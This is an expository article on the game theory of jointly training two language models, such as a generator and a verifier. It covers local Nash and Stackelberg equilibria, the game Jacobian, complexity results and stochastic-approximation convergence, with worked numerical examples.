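# Local Nash equilibria and stochastic approximation in two-player training of language models

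## Two models trained on each other's outputs

Two-player training of language models means training two models together, or one model in two roles, so that each one's reward depends on what the other does. The pair is often a generator, which produces answers, and a verifier, which judges or challenges them. Another common pair is an attacker and a defender. Researchers ask whether such training settles at a Nash equilibrium, the game theory term for a state in which neither side can do better by changing alone. To work out whether a noisy training run gets there, they use stochastic approximation, the theory of iterations that take small steps based on noisy estimates.

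### One line of a tax form

Yu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation*, trained a generator and a verifier to fill in US tax returns. In one worked example, the generator has to complete line 15 of Form 1040, taxable income. It writes $146,000, but its own explanation gives an income of $161,697 and a standard deduction of $14,600, which leaves $147,097. The verifier can object or stay silent. It objects, citing the wage entries behind the income figure and redoing the subtraction. The generator then drafts a revision, $147,097, and can either keep its first draft or submit the new one. It submits the revision, which is correct.

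On another return, however, the generator entered an incorrect income of $131,131, citing the prior year's income, and the verifier marked the line correct. The error remained because the generator can revise only after an objection.

An answer key determines the rewards during training. The verifier receives 1 for objecting to a wrong draft or staying silent on a correct one, and 0 otherwise. After an objection, the generator receives 1 if the version it submits is correct. The average reward for a given behavior therefore depends on the other model. For example, a verifier that objects to everything averages 0.6 when the generator gets 60% of its drafts wrong, but 0.2 once the generator has improved and gets only 20% wrong.

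### Players, rewards and equilibrium

In game theory's terms, each model is a player. A player's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible output in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which is determined by its parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). The generator's parameters are x and the verifier's are y. A reward is a player's score for one exchange, and a player's objective is its average reward over all tasks and the randomness in both models' outputs. The generator's objective is J₁(x, y) and the verifier's is J₂(x, y). Each objective depends on both sets of parameters, but the generator can change only x and the verifier only y.

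A small game with made-up payoffs illustrates the consequence. The generator can work out a line carefully or guess, and the verifier can check the line or accept it unchecked. Working carefully and checking both take effort. Each cell lists the generator's payoff first, then the verifier's.

| | Verifier checks | Verifier waves it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator is careful** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
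| **Generator guesses** | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

A best response is the choice that maximises a player's objective while the other player stays fixed. If the verifier checks, the generator's best response is care (a payoff of 2 rather than 0). If the generator is careful, the verifier's best response is to stop checking (3 rather than 2). The generator then does better by guessing, and the verifier does better by checking again, so the cycle repeats and no cell of the table is stable.

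The players can also randomise. Suppose the generator is careful two times in three and the verifier checks one time in three. The generator then averages 2 whether it is careful or guesses, because guessing earns 3 in the two thirds of cases where the verifier doesn't check. The verifier also averages 2 whether or not it checks. Neither can gain by switching, so each policy is a best response to the other, which is what defines a Nash equilibrium.

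This equilibrium is mediocre. The generator guesses a third of the time, and two lines in nine are guesses that nobody checked. If the generator were always careful and the verifier always trusted it, the verifier would earn 3 instead of 2 and the generator would lose nothing. An equilibrium can miss this improvement because it rules out only the gains that one player can make alone. The better arrangement isn't an equilibrium itself, because the generator would start guessing.

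The table describes a general-sum game, in which the two players' payoffs need not be related. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. If the designer makes this game zero-sum by replacing the verifier's payoffs with the negatives of the generator's, the outcome changes, and the generator is careful all the time at every equilibrium. The generator's payoffs don't change, so the difference comes entirely from how the designer rewards the verifier. The tax-form game is general-sum, since both players' rewards depend on whether the line is correct.

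John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. This guarantee doesn't extend to games in which the players' options are the parameters of neural networks. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* that the objectives in these games lack the curvature that existence proofs need, so there may be no equilibrium. Even where one exists, finding it is much harder than finding the best parameters for a single network, and gradient methods can't be expected to do even that. Researchers therefore study local equilibria, in which no player can do better by making a small change to its own parameters.

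### How the updates work

Language-model players mostly learn by policy gradient. The model writes an answer, something scores it, and the update shifts the parameters to make a well-scored answer more likely and a badly scored one less likely. In the form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives, the step is proportional to

A · ∇ log π(answer),

where ∇ log π(answer) is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more probable, and A, the advantage, is how much better the answer did than average. The formula needs nothing from the scorer except a number, so the scorer can be an answer key, a person or another model. The price is noise: each step rests on a handful of sampled answers, and another handful would have given a different step.

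*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a way to estimate the advantage with little compute. The model answers the same question many times (64 in the original experiments), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, its advantage is about +1.73 and the others' are about −0.58 each. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so a verifier that accepts everything gives the generator no training signal. Lambert also notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong. GRPO's average step is therefore not quite the gradient of average reward, and a convergence proof has to allow for the difference.

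Most of these methods add a KL penalty. The player maximises its average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those of a fixed reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which a learned reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

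For a fixed reward, the best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β). If a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one, its odds against the wrong one rise by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1, and by e²⁵, about 72 billion, at β = 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*. (GRPO applies the penalty token by token, so this is only a rough guide to that experiment.) A penalty that small hardly restrains where training ends up, and Lambert reports that many reasoning runs now use no penalty at all. Proofs that rely on the penalty may therefore say little about such runs in practice.

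Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse, working back from a policy to the reward it would be best for. That reward is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's, plus a constant that cancels when comparing two answers to one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues therefore skip the separate reward model and train the policy on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, with an ordinary classification loss to widen the gap between the two log ratios. The model doesn't have to generate anything during training. A game can also supply the pairs, and a natural pair is objecting to a draft and staying silent on the same draft.

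### Why joint training is different

In ordinary training the objective is fixed. A small enough step along its gradient improves it on average, and an engineer can track the run by watching one curve. With two players, each player's step changes the other's objective. The generator updates x to do better against the current verifier, then the verifier updates, and the new x may do worse than the old one did.

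Letcher and colleagues give a minimal example in which each player has one scalar parameter. Converted to maximisation, the objectives are J₁ = −xy and J₂ = xy, a zero-sum game with its equilibrium at x = 0, y = 0. Each player follows its own gradient, so x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. Real updates take finite steps, which move the players away from the equilibrium. If both players update at once with step size η, the squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + η² each step, and at η = 0.1 the distance itself doubles about every 140 steps.

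Neither objective tracks progress, since both swing up and down. The smooth path returns to where it started, so no other function of x and y can keep rising or keep falling along it either. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) makes the general point that there is no reason to expect the players' combined gradients to be the gradient of any single function. If they were, the derivative of x's rate with respect to y would equal the derivative of y's rate with respect to x, but here the two derivatives are −1 and 1.

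Game theorists call games that pass the test potential games. The obvious example is a game in which both players share one objective, where joint training is ordinary hill-climbing with the parameters split between the players. Most generator-verifier set-ups give the two roles different rewards, so they are not guaranteed to be potential games.

Despite this difficulty, there is a reason to update both models rather than freeze one: a frozen model becomes outdated as its partner changes. In the experiments of *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a generator kept improving against a frozen verifier, but the verifier's error rate rose because it was judging answers unlike those it could handle. Updating both lowered the error rate and gave better results on all five benchmarks. *V1* (2026) isolates the effect more cleanly. It compares two training setups, each of which trains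 one model to both generate and verify. One setup used verification examples freshly sampled from the current model, while the other used examples sampled from the base model before training. The fresh samples gave better results on every benchmark.

*CoVerRL* (2026) goes further and does without an answer key. One model acts as both generator and verifier, and the answer that its samples agree on serves as a provisional label. The verifier learns to filter out agreed answers that are wrong, the cleaner labels improve the generator, and the better generator produces better labels. Presumably bad labels can also make the verifier worse, so that it lets more bad labels through. These comparisons are decent evidence that updating both sides helps, but a higher benchmark score doesn't show whether the two sides have converged, or would with more training.

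### From noisy measurements to language models

Stochastic approximation dates to 1951, when Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed how to find the point where a function equals zero when every measurement of it is noisy. Their method takes a step in the direction each measurement indicates and shrinks the steps at a suitable rate. Stochastic gradient descent belongs to the same family of methods. The function is the gradient, and the noise comes from estimating it on a random batch of examples.

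Later researchers extended the theory to two coupled iterations that run at different speeds. Actor-critic learning, a form of reinforcement learning, works this way. An actor chooses actions, a critic estimates how good they are, and each learns from the other. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) describe a result by Prasad and colleagues that such training reaches a local Nash equilibrium if the critic learns faster than the actor. Heusel and colleagues then applied the argument to generative adversarial networks.

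Two-player training became famous with generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014). A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The generator is trained to make the discriminator classify its images as real. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data/(p_data + p_g), where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of the image under the real data and under the generator. At the game's solution, the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. The convergence proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum before each generator step. In practice, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated single steps, and they acknowledged that the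 guarantee does not apply to real networks. They also warned against training the generator too far ahead of the discriminator, since it may then produce the same few images repeatedly.

In image generation, the discriminator's gradient can flow back through the image into the generator because pixel values are continuous. Text consists of discrete tokens, which block the gradient, so the generator has to learn from a reward by policy gradient, which is noisier. Adversarial training is still used with language models. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) lists two recent examples, among others: GAD, which uses a discriminator to copy a proprietary model's abilities without seeing its output probabilities, and GAR, which trains a model that composes problems against one that proves formal theorems. The tax-form paper also carries over the convergence theory, applying Robbins and Monro's step-size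 conditions to its two language models.

Any claim that such a pair converges to an equilibrium needs a definition of settling and an account of when training settles. Settling can mean that neither player can gain or that the updates have stopped. These are different conditions, and the circling game has an equilibrium that training never reaches. When training settles depends on the step sizes, the noise, the two players' relative speeds and the shape of the game around the point in question. A real run may violate a proof's assumptions about any of these.

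A convergence theorem does not by itself show that training converges to a good point. In the payoff table, the generator guesses a third of the time at a genuine equilibrium. Even with one player, reinforcement learning can converge to a poor policy without any diagnostic sign that it has done so, as Rawat (2026) cautions in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

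## Local equilibria and the points where gradient learning settles

A training run has settled when both models stop changing. With gradient learning, this happens at a stationary point, a pair of parameter settings at which each player's gradient of its own objective is zero: ∂J₁/∂x = 0 and ∂J₂/∂y = 0. The two gradients together form the game vector field, v(x, y) = (∂J₁/∂x, ∂J₂/∂y), which gives the direction in which joint training moves the pair. A stationary point may not be an equilibrium, because a player's gradient is also zero at a minimum of the objective it is trying to maximize. Training may also never reach a stationary point, because the vector field near it may point away from it.

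### Local Nash and local Stackelberg equilibria

A pair (x*, y*) is a local Nash equilibrium if J₁(x, y*) ≤ J₁(x*, y*) for every x near x*, and J₂(x*, y) ≤ J₂(x*, y*) for every y near y*. Each player is then at a local maximum of its own objective with the other player's parameters held fixed. Such a pair must be a stationary point, and neither the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of J₁ in x nor that of J₂ in y can have a positive eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue of both Hessians is negative at a stationary point, it is a strict local Nash equilibrium, meaning that any small change to one player's parameters alone lowers that player's objective.

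In the remaining case, the flat one, some eigenvalue is zero. In the circling game J₁ = −xy, J₂ = xy, each player's second derivative with respect to its own variable is zero at the equilibrium. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, cite a proof that in almost all smooth games, every local Nash equilibrium is strict. Language models are among the exceptions. In a standard attention layer, multiplying the query weights by a constant and dividing the key weights by the same constant leaves every output unchanged, so the objective is exactly flat in that direction. Theorems that assume strict curvature can apply, at best, to the directions that change the model's output.

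A Nash equilibrium suits players who move simultaneously. Often, though, one player in effect commits first, as when a generator's style stays fixed for a while and the verifier adapts to it. A local Stackelberg equilibrium fits this case. The player who commits first, the leader, cannot gain by a small change, given that the other player, the follower, then responds with its best nearby strategy.

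Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, give the conditions for zero-sum games. Take player 1 as the leader. The pair must be a stationary point, and the follower's Hessian must have only negative eigenvalues, so that the follower has a single best response r(x) near y*. The leader's objective along that response, J₁(x, r(x)), must then curve downwards. With one parameter per player, this last condition reads

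∂²J₁/∂x² − (∂²J₁/∂x∂y)² / (∂²J₁/∂y²) < 0.

The denominator is positive because J₁ is the negative of the follower's objective, so the condition subtracts a nonnegative term from ∂²J₁/∂x². This makes it easier to meet than the Nash condition ∂²J₁/∂x² < 0, so in a zero-sum game every strict local Nash equilibrium is also a local Stackelberg equilibrium.

The converse fails. Let J₁ = x² + 2xy + y²/2 and J₂ = −J₁, a game that Fiez and Ratliff use as a building block. The origin isn't a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 is at a minimum of its own objective there. But if player 1, the leader, moves to x, the best response of player 2, the follower, is y = −2x. Player 1 then gets J₁(x, −2x) = x² − 4x² + 2x² = −x², which is less than the 0 it gets at the origin.

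In a general-sum game, the leader's first-order condition also changes, because it includes the indirect effect of x on J₁ through the follower's response, and that effect need not be zero. A local Stackelberg equilibrium may therefore not be a stationary point, in which case two players who each follow their own gradient will not settle there.

### The game Jacobian

To find out whether learning is drawn to a stationary point, take a small displacement from it and follow what happens. Close to the point the vector field is approximately linear, so the displacement changes at a rate equal to a matrix times the displacement. The matrix is the game Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of v. With one parameter per player its rows are (a, b) and (c, d), where

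a = ∂²J₁/∂x², b = ∂²J₁/∂x∂y, c = ∂²J₂/∂x∂y, d = ∂²J₂/∂y².

Every displacement is then a combination of terms that behave like e^{λt}, one for each eigenvalue λ. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, every term decays and the point attracts. If any has a positive real part, almost every displacement grows. If the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, the neglected higher-order terms determine whether the point attracts. For a 2 × 2 matrix, both eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when a + d < 0 and ad − bc > 0. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) uses this test to classify two-player games in which each player has one parameter.

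The strict Nash condition is a < 0 and d < 0. It doesn't involve b and c, which measure how much one player's gradient changes when the other player moves, because a Nash equilibrium is defined by moving only one player at a time. Learning moves both players, so where it settles also depends on b and c, and this is the only reason equilibria and attractors differ.

The payoff table with the careful or guessing generator is a borderline case. Suppose each player has one parameter, which is the log-odds of being careful for the generator and the log-odds of checking for the verifier. At the equilibrium, where the generator is careful two times in three and the verifier checks one time in three, the Jacobian has rows (0, 4/27) and (−4/27, 0). Its eigenvalues are ±4i/27, and learning circles the equilibrium without approaching it.

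### An attractor that isn't an equilibrium

Take the zero-sum game

J₁ = −x² − 2xy − y²/2, J₂ = x² + 2xy + y²/2.

Player 1's gradient is −2x − 2y and player 2's is 2x + y. Both are zero only at the origin. The Jacobian has rows (−2, −2) and (2, 1), so its trace is −1 and its determinant is −2 + 4 = 2. The eigenvalues solve λ² + λ + 2 = 0, so λ = (−1 ± i√7)/2. Both have real part −½, so the players spiral into the origin. They also do so with a finite step size η < ½, because each update multiplies each eigenvector component by 1 + ηλ, whose squared magnitude, 1 − η + 2η², is then below 1.

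But player 2's own second derivative is d = 1. With x held at zero, J₂ = y²/2, so player 2 is at the minimum of its objective and would gain by moving in either direction.

Following one deviation explains why it stays anyway. Say player 2 moves to y = 0.1, which earns it 0.005. Player 1's gradient is now negative, and it moves towards its best response, x = −0.1. There J₂ = 0.01 − 0.02 + 0.005 = −0.005, so the gain has become a loss of the same size. Player 2's gradient has also changed sign, from +0.1 to −0.1, which sends it back. Player 1's reaction holds player 2 in place. The origin is in fact a local Stackelberg equilibrium with player 2 as the leader, since J₂(−y, y) = −y²/2. With player 1 as the leader it isn't one, because the follower would be at a minimum. (Fiez and Ratliff, who study this game up to scale, find that the origin stops attracting once player 2 learns more than twice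 as fast as player 1.)

A generator and verifier at such a point would appear to have converged, because their updates would shrink toward zero and training restarted nearby would return to the same point. But if an engineer froze the generator and trained only the verifier, the verifier would immediately improve.

### An equilibrium that learning leaves

Now let both players share one objective:

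J₁ = J₂ = −x²/2 − y²/2 + 2xy.

Player 1's gradient is −x + 2y and player 2's is −y + 2x, and both are again zero at the origin. Player 1's objective is −x²/2 when y = 0, and player 2's is −y²/2 when x = 0. If either player alone moves away from the origin by any amount, its own objective falls, so the origin is a strict Nash equilibrium.

The Jacobian has rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1), and its eigenvalues are 1 and −3. Displacements in which the players move by opposite amounts shrink, with eigenvalue −3, while any displacement in which they move together grows, with eigenvalue 1. When both parameters equal s, the shared objective is J(s, s) = −s²/2 − s²/2 + 2s² = s², so the players gain jointly from a move that neither would make alone. From x = 0.01, y = 0, the sum x + y grows like e^t and the difference x − y shrinks like e^{−3t}. By t = 5 both parameters are near 0.74 and the shared objective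 has risen from almost zero to about 0.55.

Only starting points exactly on the line x = −y lead to the origin, and a random start has zero probability of landing on that line. Mazumdar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for strict saddle points, which are stationary points with some attracting directions, some repelling directions and no neutral ones. If the gradients are smooth and the steps small, the starting points from which gradient learning converges to strict saddle points have zero volume. Even a random start in an arbitrarily small ball around the equilibrium therefore has zero probability of converging to one. The result holds when each player has its own learning rate. It also extends to noisy gradients, provided the noise averages to zero, has bounded variance and has a component in every direction, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

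### What the type of game rules out

The shortcut for 2 × 2 matrices shows which of these failures can occur in which games. In a zero-sum game c = −b, so ad − bc = ad + b². At a strict Nash equilibrium a and d are both negative, which makes a + d negative and ad + b² positive, so the equilibrium always attracts. But a large b can also make ad + b² positive when a and d have opposite signs, and if a + d is negative too, a point that isn't an equilibrium attracts.

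In a potential game, every player's gradient comes from one shared function, so c = b and ad − bc = ad − b². At an attracting point, ad > b² and a + d < 0, so a and d are both negative. Every attractor is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but a strict Nash equilibrium with b² > ad is a saddle point. In a general-sum game, b and c are unrelated, and there can be attractors that are not Nash equilibria as well as Nash equilibria that are not attractors.

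| Game | Does every strict local Nash equilibrium attract? | Is every attracting stationary point a local Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | Yes | No |
| Potential | No | Yes |
| General-sum | No | No |

Mazumdar and colleagues prove the same pattern for any number of parameters. For zero-sum games, they multiply the Jacobian on both sides by an arbitrary displacement. The cross terms cancel, leaving the sum of the two players' own curvatures. This sum is negative at a strict Nash equilibrium, so every eigenvalue has a negative real part. For potential games, the Jacobian is the Hessian of the shared function. If all its eigenvalues are negative, so are those of each player's block.

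Interaction between the players can thus stabilize a point in a zero-sum game and destabilize one in a shared-objective game. In the zero-sum example above, weakening the 2xy terms to xy makes ad − bc equal to −1, and the origin no longer attracts. In the shared-objective example, weakening 2xy to xy/2 makes the origin attract. Chasnov and colleagues show the same contrast in games with two parameters per player, in a companion paper on players with many parameters.

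The equilibria that learning avoids are little cause for concern in a potential game. Mazumdar and colleagues show that if learning converges in such a game, it almost surely converges to a local maximum of the shared function, which is also a Nash equilibrium. The equilibria it avoids are those, like the origin above, that the players could improve on together. There is more reason for concern in a general-sum game, because there may be no shared function to climb, and learning may converge to a point that is not an equilibrium or never settle.

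To see how common avoided equilibria are, Mazumdar and colleagues examined linear-quadratic games, a standard benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Two players steer a system with a two-dimensional state. The next state is a linear function of the current one and of both players' inputs, each player's policy is linear in the state, and each pays a quadratic cost. A known procedure computes a global Nash equilibrium of these games without any learning. For each setting of player 2's cost weights, the researchers drew 1,000 random systems, computed the equilibrium and checked the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian there. At the worst settings about a quarter of the games had a Nash equilibrium that was a strict saddle point. (They give the share at the best settings as 0% in one sentence and at least 5% in the next.)

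Mazumdar and colleagues didn't run policy gradient on these games; they concluded from the theorem that it would avoid the equilibria. The result is still striking for such simple games, because policy gradient provably finds the optimum of the corresponding single-player problem. They expect saddle-point equilibria to be very common with more complicated policies and costs. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, and its results for systems with a two-dimensional state don't establish how common such equilibria are for language models.

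### Games without an equilibrium

Each example so far had an equilibrium, but *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) shows that some ordinary adversarial training games have none. In its example, the data come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ > 1 in every direction. The generator turns standard normal noise z into Wz + u, under a constraint that stops the matrix W from stretching the noise. The generator can therefore shift its output by any amount but cannot spread it widely enough to match the data.

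The one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN illustrates the problem. The discriminator scores each sample with a function whose slope is at most 1, and is trained to make real data score higher on average than generated data. The generator is trained to raise the score of its own output. It matches the data most closely with its full spread and no shift (u = 0). The real data are still wider, so the discriminator's best response is the score |x|, which increases with distance from the centre. The generator can then raise its average score by shifting all its output to one side, so at u = 0 it is at a minimum with respect to the shift, as player 2 was in the spiralling game.

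Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that no Nash equilibrium exists in this case, nor in the original GAN with an unrestricted discriminator. They also prove that one further variant with a quadratic discriminator lacks even a local Nash equilibrium. In their abstract, they describe the absence of local equilibria more broadly than this result covers.

Whether an equilibrium exists depends on what the generator can represent. If it can reproduce the data exactly, an equilibrium exists, as in the original GAN analysis. Even if the generator can't reproduce the data, the Wasserstein games have a Nash equilibrium when the data are narrower than anything it can produce.

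Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested trained networks. They ran three standard GAN methods on two image datasets for 200,000 generator steps, froze the discriminator, and trained the generator for another 10,000. At a Nash equilibrium, this extra training could not have improved the generator's objective. In all six runs the objective improved rapidly, while the images got much worse. These GANs had learned to produce decent images without being at a Nash equilibrium. This doesn't prove that their games had no Nash equilibrium. The runs may also have been near a Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator as leader, where the generator could still gain against a frozen discriminator.

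### The cost of finding one

Restricting the players to a bounded region doesn't guarantee an equilibrium either. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a simple example. Written as maximisation, the objectives are J₁ = −(x − y)² and J₂ = (x − y)², with both parameters between 0 and 1. If the parameters match, player 2 gains by moving away, and if they differ, player 1 gains by moving closer. Deciding whether a game of this kind has an equilibrium is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many problems that have no known one.

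Daskalakis and colleagues therefore relax the definition. A pair is an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium if neither player can gain ε or more by a move of length δ or less. If δ is tiny compared with ε, every point qualifies. If δ is as large as the whole region, there may again be no solution. Between these extremes, a solution always exists when δ < √(2ε/L), where L bounds how fast the gradients change. The proof applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to a single gradient step of both players. By that theorem, any continuous map of a box into itself leaves at least one point fixed.

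This guarantee is weak because every stationary point satisfies it, including minima of a player's payoff. A move of length δ from a stationary point can gain at most Lδ²/2, which is less than ε for exactly these values of δ. In the matching game, any pair with x = y qualifies, although player 2 could gain by moving in either direction. The origin of the spiralling game also qualifies. The guarantee therefore establishes only that an approximate stationary point exists, which may or may not be close to a true local equilibrium.

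Even this modest target is hard to find. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient method. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is also in this class. They also show that any algorithm must evaluate the objective and its gradient a number of times that is exponential in at least one of four quantities: the number of parameters, the required accuracy 1/ε, and the maximum rates at which the objective and its gradient can change. With a single objective, gradient descent needs only a number of steps proportional to L/ε.

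The gap arises from the missing progress curve. When both players improve the same objective, its value measures how far they have come along a path of improvements. With opposed objectives, a path can be extremely long or loop back on itself, and local information does not reveal this.

The 2020 proof does not cover two networks with separate parameters, because it needed coupled constraints, under which one player's permitted moves depend on the other player's position. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, removed this requirement by proving the problem PPAD-hard when each parameter ranges from 0 to 1. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) added an exponential lower bound on queries for the same region. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization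 for Quadratic Polynomials*, then showed that the problem stays hard even for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms.

The number of parameters matters more. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, studied players with one parameter each and found that any deterministic method needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy raises the bound tenfold. They also showed that no method can run in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy, unless CLS, a class of problems widely believed to be hard, turns out to be easy. That rules out finding very precise answers quickly, but a plain grid search would still find a rough one. The exponential bounds apply only when there are many parameters, as there are in language models.

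These are all worst-case results. The proofs construct objectives whose solutions are hard to find, and there is no evidence that tax forms or mathematics problems produce similar objectives. The results do rule out a proof of fast convergence for every smooth two-player game, even to an approximate stationary point. Such a proof for a generator and a verifier must therefore use specific properties of their rewards.

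### How far a small change reaches

A local equilibrium only rules out gains from small changes to a player's parameters, so for a language model it is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. If players could vary their policies directly, the two would be equivalent. A player's average reward is linear in its policy, so following a better policy in 1% of exchanges and its current one in the rest would give it 1% of the full gain. Whenever a better policy exists, a slight shift towards it therefore raises the player's reward, which means that a local equilibrium among all policies is also a Nash equilibrium. But a network can only shift its policy by changing its weights, and there may be no slight change of weights that produces the required shift. For example, a generator that copies last year's income might need coordinated changes in many layers before it reads the wage entries instead,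 with every partial change lowering its reward. It would then be at a local maximum even though a much better policy existed.

Keswani, Mangoubi and colleagues (2020) raise a different objection to the small neighbourhood in *GANs with First-Order Greedy Discriminators*. A discriminator trained for many small steps can end up far from where it began, so it makes little sense to judge the generator only against nearby discriminators. In their version, the discriminator may follow any path along which its objective keeps rising, and the generator is scored only afterwards. Their algorithm proposes a random change to the generator, trains the discriminator until its gradient is nearly zero, and tends to keep the change if the generator's score has improved.

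For bounded, smooth objectives, they prove that this method reaches an approximate equilibrium of the new kind from any starting point, in a polynomial number of gradient evaluations. This doesn't conflict with the hardness results, because the new equilibrium requires only that randomly proposed changes to the generator seldom help. In a model with billions of parameters, a helpful change could exist and almost never be proposed.

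Gradient learning can also stall when a policy puts almost no probability on some action, and the stall is easy to mistake for an equilibrium. In the payoff table, the verifier's gradient with respect to its log-odds of checking is q(1 − q)(2 − 3p), where q is its probability of checking and p is the generator's probability of being careful. Suppose the verifier learned to check only one line in a million during a long spell of careful work, and the generator has since switched to guessing almost every time. The verifier now earns about 0 and would earn 2 by checking, but its gradient is only about 0.000002. Raising its log-odds by 1 would add about 0.0000034 to its average reward, so it passes any reasonable (ε, δ) test. To check half the time, it would have to raise its log-odds by nearly 14. The generator earns about 3 by guessing and would not gain by changing.

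Sampling makes this worse. With 64 samples per question, as in *DeepSeekMath*, a one-in-a-million action appears in about one group in 15,600. When it appears, GRPO gives it a large advantage, about 7.9 if the other 63 samples all get zero reward, but the remaining groups give no signal. This isn't strictly a stationary point, since the gradient is never exactly zero, and with enough time the verifier would start checking again. Over the length of an actual training run, though, both models would appear to have stopped changing.

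## How noisy training steps follow a differential equation

The game Jacobian describes smooth motion along the game vector field, but a training run moves in finite, noisy steps. The central result of the differential-equation method is that noisy updates with shrinking steps follow the limiting differential equation, dz/dt = v(z), more and more closely, where z = (x, y) stands for both players' parameters. Lennart Ljung introduced the method in 1977, and for about twenty years most researchers applied it to a single objective, where the smooth motion can only climb. Benaïm (1996), in *A Dynamical System Approach to Stochastic Approximations*, worked out where the updates can end up without assuming anything special about the motion, which is the general version that games need.

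### From separate updates to a curve

Write each update as

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ + ηₙ (v(zₙ) + Uₙ + bₙ),

where ηₙ is the step size. The bias bₙ is the gap between the average direction of the update and the true gradients v(zₙ). The noise Uₙ is whatever remains, so it averages zero given everything that happened before step n. If two groups of sampled answers give the generator different gradients, the difference is noise. If every group tends to err in the same direction, the error is bias. Any update rule fits this form, and the theorems differ only in what they assume about the three ingredients.

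Next, we let the run's time advance by ηₙ at step n and join the successive points with straight lines. This gives a continuous curve that can be compared with solutions of the differential equation. A thousand updates cover 100 units of this time with a constant step size of 0.1, and about 7.5 with step sizes of 1/n.

Suppose an exact solution starts at the curve's position at time t, and we follow both over a window of fixed length T. Noise, bias and the finite length of the steps push the curve off the solution, and the vector field can then widen the gap by a factor of at most e^(LT), where L bounds how fast the field changes from place to place. Since T is fixed, the curve stays close to the solution if the errors made inside the window are small.

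The bias contributes at most T times its largest value in the window. The noise contributes Σ ηₖUₖ, and much of it cancels because its average is zero. The expected square of this sum is at most Σ ηₖ²σ², where σ² bounds the variance of the noise. With steps of 1/n, this bound is at most about σ²/n for a window that starts at step n, so at step 10,000 the accumulated noise is typically no more than 1% of σ, however long the window. If the squared steps have a finite sum over the whole run, the accumulated noise exceeds any given error threshold in only finitely many windows.

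The curve is therefore an asymptotic pseudo-trajectory, which means that for every fixed T, the largest gap between the curve and the exact solution within a window of length T tends to zero as the window moves later. The exact solution restarts from the curve at the beginning of each window, so small errors can still add up across windows, and the curve need not stay near any single solution forever.

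*The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) makes this argument for a family of methods for zero-sum games. *A Unified Stochastic Approximation Framework for Learning in Games* (Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher, 2022) extends it to any number of players who each maximise their own payoff.

### Where the curve can end up

The limit set of a run is the set of points to which it keeps returning arbitrarily closely. If the curve is a bounded asymptotic pseudo-trajectory, its limit set is internally chain transitive. That means the motion maps the set onto itself, and one can get from any point of the set to any other, without leaving the set, by alternating long stretches of the motion with tiny jumps. This must be possible no matter how long the stretches are required to be and how small the jumps. Late in a run, the curve itself moves this way, with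 the remaining errors acting as the jumps.

An example is a bead on an upright wire hoop in thick oil, which slides down either side to the bottom but can also balance at the top. The bottom point and the top point are each internally chain transitive. The whole hoop isn't, because tiny jumps can't carry the bead back up from the bottom. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* makes the same distinction using a circle with two rest points.

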